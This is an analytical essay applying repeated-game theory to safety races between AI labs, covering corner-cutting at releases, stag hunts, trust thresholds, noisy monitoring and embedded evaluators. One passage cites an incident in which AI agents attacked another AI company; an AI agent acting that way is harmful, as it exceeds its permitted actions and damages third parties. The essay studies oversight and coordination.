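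### When cutting corners could win outright

A release might also matter more because it could end the competition. Suppose a lab that cuts corners while its rival is careful has probability *w* of getting far enough ahead to win outright. It then collects a prize *V* on top of the usual *a*, and there are no more releases. If both labs cut corners, neither gains a lead, so neither wins.

Take a case in which only one release offers this chance, with *m* ordinary releases to follow. If an opportunist is careful at the decisive release, the most it can hope for is mutual care until the last release and a betrayal there. That is worth 1 + (*m* - 1) + *a*, or *m* + *a*. If it cuts corners while the other lab is careful, it gets *a* + *wV*, and it can make sure of at least 0 from any releases that follow. It therefore does better to cut corners whenever

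*wV* > *m*.

The prior doesn't appear in this condition, so when it holds, an opportunist will cut corners even if it is certain that the other lab is a reciprocator that would never forgive it. If the opportunist wins, the other lab has no later release at which to punish it, and if it doesn't win, the other lab can at most withhold cooperation for the *m* releases that remain. With nine releases to come, a 9% chance of winning is enough if the prize is worth 100 releases of mutual care, and a 0.9% chance is enough if it is worth 1,000. With one release to come, those figures are 1% and 0.1%.

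Tit-for-tat deters even less because it forgives. A rival facing a known reciprocator can try for the prize and, if it fails, make up for it at the next release and return to mutual care. With the running payoffs and at least two releases to come, this is better than staying careful if *wV* is above 1 + *w*(*m* - 1). For a prize of 100 with nine releases to come, a chance of winning above about 1.1% is enough.

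If both labs can see a decisive release coming, it takes the place of the final release. Suppose it is release 6 and *wV* is above *m*, and suppose that the committed lab is of the unforgiving kind, to keep the calculation simple. The rival will cut corners at release 6 whatever happens before, so release 5 becomes the next-to-last release that matters. By being careful at release 5, the rival keeps its chance of catching a committed lab off guard at release 6, which is now worth *a* + *wV*. It is willing to be careful at release 5 if

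*p* ≥ -*b*/(1 - *b* + *wV*).

This is the earlier formula with *wV* in place of (*S* - 1)*a*. An expected prize of 13.5 has the same effect at release 5 as *S* = 10 had at release 9, so a 3.3% chance is enough. The prize gives the rival a reason to behave well just before the decisive release and then cut corners on it.

The situation is different if every release offers the same chance of winning. An opportunist then has no need to hurry, because it can be careful now, collect 1, and try for the prize next time. But it can only afford to wait if it trusts the other lab not to try first. Let *L* be the cost of being beaten outright. At the next-to-last release, the rival gets one attempt at the prize against a reciprocator whether it cuts corners now or later, so *V* drops out of the comparison. The risk of being beaten does not, and the rival is careful only if

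*p* ≥ (-*b* + *wL*)/(1 - *b* + *wL*).

If *L* is 100 and *w* is 1%, the chance of a reciprocator has to be at least 60%. If *w* is 5%, it has to be at least 85%. So a final release that matters more makes trust at the release before it more worthwhile, but a risk of being beaten outright makes that trust harder to justify.

Every release that could be decisive is therefore a possible final release, and the labs help decide whether it is. They can't tell from a schedule of ten releases how many chances to retaliate they will have, because the third may turn out to be the last if one of them cuts corners on it.

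A lead can also weaken punishment without ending the game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that develop at a slow shared pace, where each sees the other's progress only after a delay. If one firm secretly speeds up, the other starts racing once it finds out, but by then the first firm has a lead. Since both now advance at full speed, the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profit from it. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes speeding up more tempting. For a middle range of risks, slow development is an equilibrium only if the delay is below a limit. Winning outright is the extreme case, because later racing then takes back none of the gain.

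### An earlier model of a race for a prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*. They found that reciprocity can keep AI development safe when supremacy is a long way off, but is irrelevant when it is near. Their revised version, *To regulate or not* (2019), sets out the model more fully.

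In the model, two developers must each complete *W* steps to achieve supremacy in some area of AI. At each step they share an income of 4, and the first to finish gets a prize of 10,000. A developer that plays safe pays 1 per step. One that plays unsafe pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. An inspector may also discover its unsafe work at any step, and it then loses that step's income.

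Han and colleagues simulate 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more, and track which strategies spread. Each player's strategy is to be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (tit-for-tat). They don't assume that developers reason about the future.

When *W* is 100, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the income of 4. Two safe players or two unsafe players split the prize equally, but an unsafe player facing a safe one gets all of it. An unsafe player also finishes 1.5 times as fast, but it keeps its earnings only if it avoids a setback. Safe play spreads only if the risk of a setback is above 1 - 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Everyone would be better off playing safe if the risk were above 1 - 1/1.5, or 33%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe play takes over even though it leaves everyone worse off.

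Adding tit-for-tat players doesn't change either figure. A tit-for-tat player is safe only at the first step and then matches its unsafe opponent, but by then it has lost the race. Its retaliation can reduce the opponent's income at later steps, though that loss is small compared with the prize.

When *W* is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and income matters far more. If nobody inspects, the formulas in Han and colleagues imply that players who are always safe do better than unsafe ones only when the risk of a setback is above 64%. Tit-for-tat players need a risk above only 25%, partly because of a generous assumption that they face no setbacks while retaliating. If they ran the same risk as other unsafe players, their threshold would be about 50%.

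Nobody in the model has a hidden type or a reputation, so it doesn't test the 1982 theorem. It also leaves out strategies that matter in practice. Fernández Domingos and Han note that models of this family have often omitted players who start unsafe and then respond to their opponent. Only the unsafe player bears the risk of a setback, although Han and colleagues report that sharing the risk between the two players doesn't change the results when supremacy is near.

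The most important assumption is that even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. A tit-for-tat player that was safe once and then kept pace would finish less than one step behind in a race of 100 steps and get none of the prize. In the release game, that would mean a *w* close to 1 for a single shortcut. If a lab slightly behind could still win some of the time, retaliation would deter shortcuts more than it does in the model.

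Researchers dispute whether AI offers such a prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It notes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage, and in its own model the costs of racing can outweigh the benefits of winning. But labs act on what their managers believe, so a lab may rush a release that they wrongly think could be decisive. Han and colleagues similarly warn that advertising human-level AI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce safety precautions, whether or not it is about to arrive.

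## When each lab prefers safety if the other does

Multiplying all four payoffs at the final release by the same number raises the stakes but leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. But the danger from a model could grow faster than the revenue, which might change the order of the payoffs. Suppose a lab that rushes the final release against a careful rival still wins customers, but expects to lose more from the added risk of a disaster that ruins both labs than it gains from those customers. Then *a* is below 1, and a lab that was sure its rival would be careful would be careful too, even with no reputation left to protect.

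### A release with two equilibria

Let *a* be 0.8 and *b* be -0.5. Against a careful rival, a lab gets 1 by being careful and 0.8 by cutting corners. Against a rival that cuts corners, it gets -0.5 by being careful and 0 by cutting corners. Each lab does best by matching the other, so in a single release it is an equilibrium for both labs to be careful, and also for both to cut corners. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them chases a hare.

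Both labs prefer the careful equilibrium, but being careful is risky for a lab that doubts its rival. It is the better choice only if the probability that the rival will be careful is at least -*b*/(1 - *a* - *b*), which is 71% with these numbers.

Backward induction no longer gives a single answer, because the labs might or might not be careful at release 10. If they expect each other to be careful then, knowing that it is the final release doesn't undermine cooperation.

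Only the final release needs to have these payoffs. Suppose that the first nine are still prisoner's dilemmas with *a* = 1.5, and that both labs are known opportunists. They plan to be careful at all ten releases, but to cut corners at every remaining release if either ever does so. A lab that cuts corners at release 9 gains 0.5 but then loses 1 at release 10, where both labs will play the worse equilibrium and cut corners. Neither therefore cuts corners, and each finishes with 10. But if both expect to cut corners at release 10 whatever happens, they have no reason to be careful at release 9, and so none at any earlier release, and each finishes with 0.

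This is a simple case of a result by Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*. They proved that if a game meets some weak conditions, repeating it enough times with a known end can support almost any average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an endless game. No player can gain by deviating from the plans that achieve this at any point, and no player needs to have an unusual type. The main condition is that the single round has, for each player, two equilibria with different payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because it has only one equilibrium. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later weakened the condition. With two players, it can be enough that one of them has two equilibrium payoffs, if promises about later rounds can get that player to act in ways that vary the other's payoff.

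Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe any repeated game as a run of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game". If the end-game has a good and a bad equilibrium with sufficiently different payoffs, the threat of the bad one keeps the players cooperating just before it. Players in earlier rounds then have later cooperation to lose as well. The threat doesn't have to grow with the length of the game, since it only has to stop the unravelling at the end.

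The result shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. If every release has *a* = 0.8, always cutting corners is also an equilibrium, however long the game. A small chance of a reciprocator would still help, because in a long game it rules out constant corner-cutting, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

Benoît and Krishna also use the end-game idea to answer Fudenberg and Maskin, who had suggested judging an equilibrium by how believable the unusual type behind it is. In the 1998 paper, all the outcomes are supported by a single type, a player who, near the end, no longer cares what happens to it. Benoît and Krishna call this "senility" rather than irrationality.

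Their proof, as written, uses a simplifying assumption that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet, but the idea is easy to apply to the release game. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of being indifferent during the last seven releases. An indifferent lab is careful in all seven if nobody has cut corners before, and cuts corners in all seven otherwise. An ordinary lab cuts corners in all seven either way. A clean record is then worth 7 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.525 to an ordinary lab, slightly more than the 0.5 it could gain by cutting corners earlier. In a game of 100 releases, both labs can therefore be careful for the first 93, even though there is no chance that either is a reciprocator. But an indifferent lab would follow any other rule just as readily, so we can't predict the outcome from the fact that such a lab is believable.

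### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines the choice of whether to start a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it and an expected damage *d* to both sides. The kind of game depends on *d* and on how much danger a second project adds once the first is under way. Conitzer works out the cases where the second project adds as much danger as the first and where it adds none. He suspects the truth is in between, so the middle column below applies the same reasoning to a second project that adds half as much danger as the first.

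| Kind of game | Second project adds *d* | Adds half of *d* | Adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain if both go ahead | *d* below 0.5 | below 0.67 | below 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | never |
| Stag hunt | never | 1 to 2 | above 1 |
| Neither wants to go ahead | above 1 | above 2 | never |

If two rushed models could each cause a separate accident, the risks nearly add up. Two independent 5% risks make a 9.75% chance of at least one accident. If the danger is that nobody can control a certain kind of system, whoever builds it, a second project may add very little risk. The prisoner's dilemma therefore fits ordinary accidents better, while the stag hunt better fits a flaw that all the labs' models share.

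Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each likes candles, but neither would light one if the other didn't. If one tenant lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too, because abstaining wouldn't change whether the house burns down. Conitzer thinks people would end up both lighting candles mainly by habit, having lit small ones safely for years before large ones replaced them. AI companies might likewise expect each other to push ahead because they always have.

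*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about superintelligence. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a disaster costs everybody *D*, and the first system causes a disaster with probability *q*. If the other side has stopped, going on alone is worth (1 - *q*)*W* - *qD*. This is negative when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), and mutual restraint is then an equilibrium. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, *q* only has to exceed 10%. The condition doesn't include the cost of losing the race, which people often cite when they insist that the race can't stop.

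The worse it is to lose, the more a side must trust the other before it stops. Suppose that *W* is 1, *D* is 9 and *q* is 20%, and that two sides who both race are equally likely to win. If the harm from losing is 1, a side should stop if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to stop. If the harm is 5, the threshold rises to 71%. The calculation also assumes that only the first system can cause a disaster, so a second project adds no danger. This is the assumption most favourable to a stag hunt.

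Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing believe, a race to build it would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the systems. States that put survival first would therefore face a "trust dilemma". Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more simply that going fast isn't clearly good even from a selfish point of view.

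Other researchers treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round version between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The choice in the release game has features of both games.

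Mutual safety might not be the better outcome in a single round. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two players who both choose Unsafe earn more in that round than two who both choose Safe. The game is a dilemma only because the risk of a setback builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe average 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe average 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. Safety is therefore better for both once the risk of a setback is above about 13%, although Unsafe still earns more in each round.

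*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that whether each side prefers safety if the other does depends partly on how close the competitors are. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state weighs the cost of a catastrophe against the value of winning. When the cost is very high, both states pause whatever the other does. At somewhat lower costs, there can be a stag hunt. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. When the cost is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium. This region includes the prisoner's dilemma, and it is dominant when the two states are nearly level. Two labs that release comparable models at about the same time are nearly level, which counts against assuming that they are in a stag hunt.

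Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Preferring that everyone pause is consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since players in both prefer mutual care to mutual corner-cutting. The difference is that in a stag hunt, a lab would keep to the pause once it was sure the others would, so the labs would need assurance about each other but no enforcement. Amodei's remark about enforcement suggests that he doesn't expect every lab to keep to a pause willingly.

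### Scaling until both firms stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that at first want to continue whatever the other does, but later would each stop if the other did. Each firm improves its technology at the same steady speed until it stops, and it can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

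In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market that becomes more valuable as technology improves. With one set of values from the paper's charts, profits grow at 0.3 per unit of time if the firms advance together. If one firm advances while its equally advanced rival stands still, its profit grows at 0.8. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and rises steadily.

By time 1.0 the disaster rate has reached 0.3, and both firms would be better off if both stopped. But each would still gain by continuing alone, so they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma until time 3.5, when the disaster rate reaches 0.8. From then on, a firm whose equally advanced rival has stopped would rather stop too.

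If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology beyond this second point. Suppose both firms are still active at time 3.5 and one of them stops. The other sees this and stops as well, because going on alone is no longer worth the risk. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and is better off doing so than letting it continue. This is the same backward induction that undid cooperation in the release game, where the last player to move always wanted to cut corners. It leads the firms to stop here because the last active firm wants to stop.

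The limit may not be safe. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology always reaches at least the point where a monopolist would stop, which is time 1.9 in the example. In the equilibrium they compute, both firms stop at 3.5. The probability of a disaster by then is 78%, compared with 22% if they had stopped at 1.0. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much harm the earlier, competitive stage can do even if the firms take every later chance to coordinate.

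The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If some risk remains for as long as the technology exists, stopping only prevents the risk from growing. A severe but constant risk then can't stop the race, and raising the overall level of risk makes the race longer. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, since firms that are likely to be ruined anyway have less reason to avoid a little more danger. They also consider a second firm that adds to the danger, as in Conitzer's first column. When one firm stops, it becomes safer for the other to continue, and they conjecture that this could make coordination harder.

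### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose now that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival. If the average delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate the limit for a simpler example that starts at the point where each firm would stop if the other did. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrinks at 0.25 with its rival's. The disaster rate is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is at least 15 units of time. With a delay of 15, the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before a disaster. At any shorter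 delay, the chance is high enough to make stopping worthwhile, because so much profit depends on survival.

With shorter delays, each firm would still like the other to stop first, since the second to stop ends up slightly ahead. Both may therefore keep racing for a time. But this lead is small when the delay is short, while each moment of racing harms both firms considerably. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some conditions on profits and risk, the average distance by which the firms overshoot the earlier limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

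### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. In the last part of their analysis, Fudenberg and Koh give each firm some chance of being a type that never stops, whatever it learns. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

The table shows a rational firm's payoff in several scenarios from the simpler example, where the average delay is two units of time and the firm's current profit is 1 per unit of time.

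| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm goes on until it hears | 5.45 |
| The firm stops first, and a rational rival stops when it hears | 3.24 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

If a firm stops and its rival never does, the firm ends up 0.44 worse off than if it had raced on. If it stops first and its rival is rational, it ends up 2.07 better off. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the firm believes the probability that its rival is rational is at least 0.44/(0.44 + 2.07), or about 17%.

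Both firms might instead expect to stop at the same moment. Each is then tempted to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting for confirmation lowers the firm's payoff by 4.55, because its own progress prolongs the danger. If the rival never stops, waiting avoids the 0.44 loss. Stopping at the agreed moment is therefore best if trust is at least 0.44/(0.44 + 4.55), or about 9%. This takes less trust than stopping first because a rational rival stops at that moment without waiting for news.

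Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two thresholds divide the possible equilibria as follows:

- When trust is below 9%, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
- Above 17%, immediate stopping is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race forever with certainty.

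In the high-trust case, two rational firms may still race forever with some probability. The upper limit on that probability is the ratio of the threshold odds that a rival is rational to the actual odds, squared. This limit is 40% at 25% trust and 4.4% at 50% trust. If one rational firm were very likely to wait for the other to stop, the other would stop first, because it would have a good chance of getting a response. Each firm must therefore be fairly unlikely to hold out forever. The ratio is squared because the firms decide independently, so their probabilities of holding out multiply.

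This limit applies only when both firms really are rational. If each has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one never stops, which leads to disaster however the other behaves.

### Why faster news can do harm

Faster news gives a firm more reason to stop first, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, which gives it more reason not to stop at an agreed moment. As news gets faster, a firm therefore needs less trust to stop first but more to stop at the same time as its rival. The figures below come from the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* for the same example.

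| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% |

Two firms with 8.3% trust in each other can agree to stop at the same moment if the average delay in news about each other is above about 2.3. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, they trust each other too little to stop together or for either to stop first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is below about 0.56, an agreed moment still wouldn't work, because each would wait to hear about the other, but a firm is willing to stop first and rely on a quick response. If a firm's trust is below 4.7%, no improvement in news can make it willing to stop first.

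A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, but only over a limited range of trust. Two firms with 20% trust can stop together at any of the four delays in the table, and they are also willing to stop first if the delay is 2 or less.

The thresholds in this example are low because racing is so dangerous. (The example also breaks a condition in the paper that the discount rate must be above 0.25, but all the payoffs remain finite.) With a disaster rate of 0.6 instead of 1, a discount rate of 0.3 and a delay of 2, the same formulas give thresholds of 64% trust for stopping together and 90% for stopping first. A firm that saw an 11% chance that its rival would never stop would then refuse to stop first. At 40%, no equilibrium would avoid disaster.

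### How doubt helps in one game and hurts in the other

The 1982 theorem and *Racing to Ruin* both add doubt about a rival's type, with opposite effects. In the release game, the rival might be a reciprocator instead of an opportunist. An opportunist benefits from being mistaken for a reciprocator, so it acts like one, and even a small chance that a lab is a reciprocator supports a long period of care. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival might be a type that never stops instead of a rational firm. A rational firm gains nothing from being mistaken for that type, because its rival then has less reason to stop. But the firm can only prove it isn't that type by stopping, which leaves it worse off if its rival really never stops.

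Any positive chance of a reciprocator can sustain cooperation if the release game is long enough. But the trust thresholds in *Racing to Ruin* don't depend on how long the firms have been racing, because a firm can stop only once and can't reverse that decision if its rival doesn't follow.

Ten separate releases would make the same doubt much less harmful. Suppose every release has *a* = 0.8, and the rival is either an ordinary lab or one that always cuts corners. Ordinary labs plan to be careful at the first release, to keep being careful as long as both labs have been, and otherwise to cut corners from then on. A lab that follows this plan gets 10 if its rival is ordinary, and loses 0.5 once if its rival always cuts corners. A lab that cuts corners at the first release gets at most 0.8. Following the plan is better if the chance that the rival is ordinary is at least 5.2%. A single release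 would require a chance of at least 71%.

That calculation assumes that the labs survive the first release and can change course after it. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart after stopping, the threat of renewed racing could lead them to stop earlier, but could also keep them racing beyond the old limit.

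## Whether a rival can tell that a release was careful

Tit-for-tat and reputation both depend on each lab learning, after every release, whether its rival was careful. But when a real lab releases a model, its rivals haven't seen most of the safety work behind it.

Rivals can see some signs of that work in a model's safety report, delays to its release, outside evaluators' findings, and their own tests of the model, but none of these is conclusive. A delay may come from extra testing or a failed training run, and a long safety report may rest on weak evidence. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with models automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had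 appeared since the model came out. It didn't think the report itself supported the conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. A rival could reasonably have read the report as a sign of either careful or careless work.

A rival can't see which tests a lab skipped, or the models it uses only internally. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests don't show what earlier versions did inside the company, or whether the company's own monitoring covered it. Apollo Research argues that these tests couldn't have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier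 in development.

### Misread releases

Suppose both labs are reciprocators, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a careful rival cut corners. When one lab makes this mistake, it cuts corners at the next release. The other copies it at the release after that, when the first is careful again. The two then take turns cutting corners and are never careful at the same release again. If either lab repeats the mistake, both cut corners from then on.

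At release *n*, a lab is careful only if all *n* - 1 readings in a chain going back to the first release were correct. With an error rate of *e*, the chance of this is (1 - *e*)^(*n* - 1). If *e* is 5%, the chance at release 10 is 63% for each lab and 40% for both together. With the running payoffs, each lab can expect 8.0 from ten releases instead of 10, and 19.9 from 100 releases instead of 100. In the 1982 theorem a longer game made cooperation easier, but here it allows more misreadings and gives their effects longer to last.

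The opposite mistake can end such a feud. If each lab also fails to notice half of the releases at which its rival cuts corners, each is careful about 91% of the time in the long run. However, an opportunist can then get away with more. Cutting corners against a known reciprocator gains it 0.5 immediately, and retaliation costs it 1.5. If the reciprocator notices cut corners with probability *d*, cutting corners raises the chance of retaliation from *e* to *d*, so it doesn't pay as long as

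1.5(*d* - *e*) ≥ 0.5.

The chance of noticing a real lapse must therefore exceed the chance of a false alarm by at least 33 percentage points. If false alarms occur 5% of the time, a lab has to notice at least 38% of its rival's lapses. If it notices half of them, it can leave about a quarter of apparent lapses unpunished, which would shorten the feuds.

The 1982 proof doesn't allow for misreadings, because it relies on a lab revealing itself as an opportunist when it cuts corners against a careful rival. If the labs can misread each other, a lab that sees its rival cut corners can't tell whether the rival is an opportunist or a reciprocator that misread an earlier release.

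Misreading also slows the growth of reputation. In the earlier example, one careful release raised a lab's reputation from 5% to 9.5%, because the rival expected an opportunist to be careful only half the time. If the rival mistakes 5% of careful releases for careless ones and half of careless releases for careful ones, a release that looks careful raises the reputation only to 6.5%, and one that looks careless lowers it to 0.9% instead of zero. At these error rates, the lab needs nine releases in a row that look careful to reach a reputation of one third, compared with four if the rival reads every release correctly.

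The exact solution for the end phase also fails with errors this large. With a prior of 5%, passing the second test raised the lab's reputation from 11% to 33%, which multiplied the odds that it is a reciprocator by four. A release that looks careful can now multiply those odds by at most 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, even if every opportunist cuts corners, so the labs would have to spread the test over several releases.

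### Reputations that fade

Noisy observation can eventually destroy a reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied endless games in which one player might be committed to a fixed way of playing and the other sees only noisy signals of its actions. Suppose the first player is in fact ordinary and would not choose the committed behaviour against an opponent who expected it. They proved that if the signals carry enough information about the player's actions, the opponent eventually becomes almost certain that the player is ordinary.

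To see why, suppose the reputation lasted. The opponent would never learn which type it faced, however many signals it saw, which is possible only if the ordinary player behaves almost exactly like the committed one. But then the opponent would attribute a bad signal to noise, so the ordinary player could depart from the committed behaviour with almost no damage to its reputation. It would do so, and the opponent would eventually learn its type from the signals.

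This result is of limited use for ten releases, or even a hundred, because it describes what happens in the limit without showing how soon it happens. Suppose a lab with a reputation for constant care secretly cuts corners at one release in ten, and the rival's error rates are the same as before. The rival would see an apparently careless release 9.5% of the time, compared with 5% if the lab were always careful. On average, it would take about 135 releases for this difference to reduce the odds that the lab is committed by a factor of ten. In a game of known length, the end phase would arrive long before that. The proof would also need some adapting, because a reciprocator responds to its rival and the committed player in this result does not.

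The slow pace has a drawback too, since a rival that needs 135 releases to detect occasional lapses can't do much to deter them.

### Pacing and racing

A rival should find it easier to observe how fast a lab is advancing than how carefully it tests, because anyone can measure the capabilities of a released model. Fudenberg and Koh analyse restraint in speed in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions' preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Above it, the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. The firms count only their own lost profits, and would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to others.

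Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on where it stands:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead races to a distance above the threshold that it has chosen in advance, then pauses until the threshold or its rival reaches it. If safety is too far behind, it never pauses.
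- Two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then rise with it. If they start slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they start far above it, they race.

Whether each profile is an equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and *g* is 0.5. Racing instead of pacing raises a firm's speed from 0.5 to 1. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (2 - 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. If only one races, its profit grows faster by 2 × 0.5 = 1. These two increases are the boundaries between the regions. The danger in the table is the constant disaster rate that would make a race starting at the threshold just as costly.

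| Danger from racing | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Level firms don't pace forever |
| 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

When the danger is below 0.5, both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together, so neither has a reason to hold back. Between 0.5 and 1, both would prefer that they both pace, but each would gain by racing if the other kept pacing, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, the danger outweighs even what a firm could gain by racing alone.

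In the middle region, firms have no guaranteed way out of a race. In an example with a danger of 0.9, one firm is slightly ahead and level with the safety threshold, and its rival always races. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, but 0.3448 if it races immediately. Pacing first is therefore not worthwhile unless the rival will follow. If both firms expect pacing, the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and the two advance safely together.

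Firms can sustain pacing in this model even when they know each other's types, because there is no known final date from which backward induction could start. In the middle region, a threat to race forever after any departure from pacing is also enough to support it. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But if the danger is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level at the threshold will race in every equilibrium, including those that rely on threats.

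So far we have assumed that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. The last part of the paper assumes instead that a firm keeps a new AI model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and that its rival learns of the model only at deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up during this lag keeps its lead after the rival finds out. Below the lower boundary, pacing still fails whatever the lag; above the upper boundary, it survives any lag; and between them, it survives only if the lag is short enough. The table applies the paper's formula to the same example, with a discount rate of 3 and a danger that stays constant above the threshold.

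| Danger above the threshold | Average time before a disaster | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 1 or less | No limit |

The less the firms fear a disaster, the sooner each must learn what the other is doing for pacing to be an equilibrium. Racing together is an equilibrium however long that takes, so even immediate news would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it.

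The model leaves out two difficulties that matter for real labs. In the model, news about a release arrives late but is always accurate, whereas a real lab's rival may never learn that the lab skipped a test. The version with a lag also treats only deployed models as dangerous, while Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may come from models used inside a company. If the model included that danger, secret racing would be less attractive to the firm doing it, but would also expose its rival to a risk the rival couldn't see.

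Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company. *Racing to Ruin* gives some reason for caution, since faster news can make coordination harder at certain levels of trust.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called such evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that a company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says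 that it can't publish some information because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and that the evaluators are there to report conclusions about that information.

The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic used a similar right heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up other developers' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on the removed evidence.

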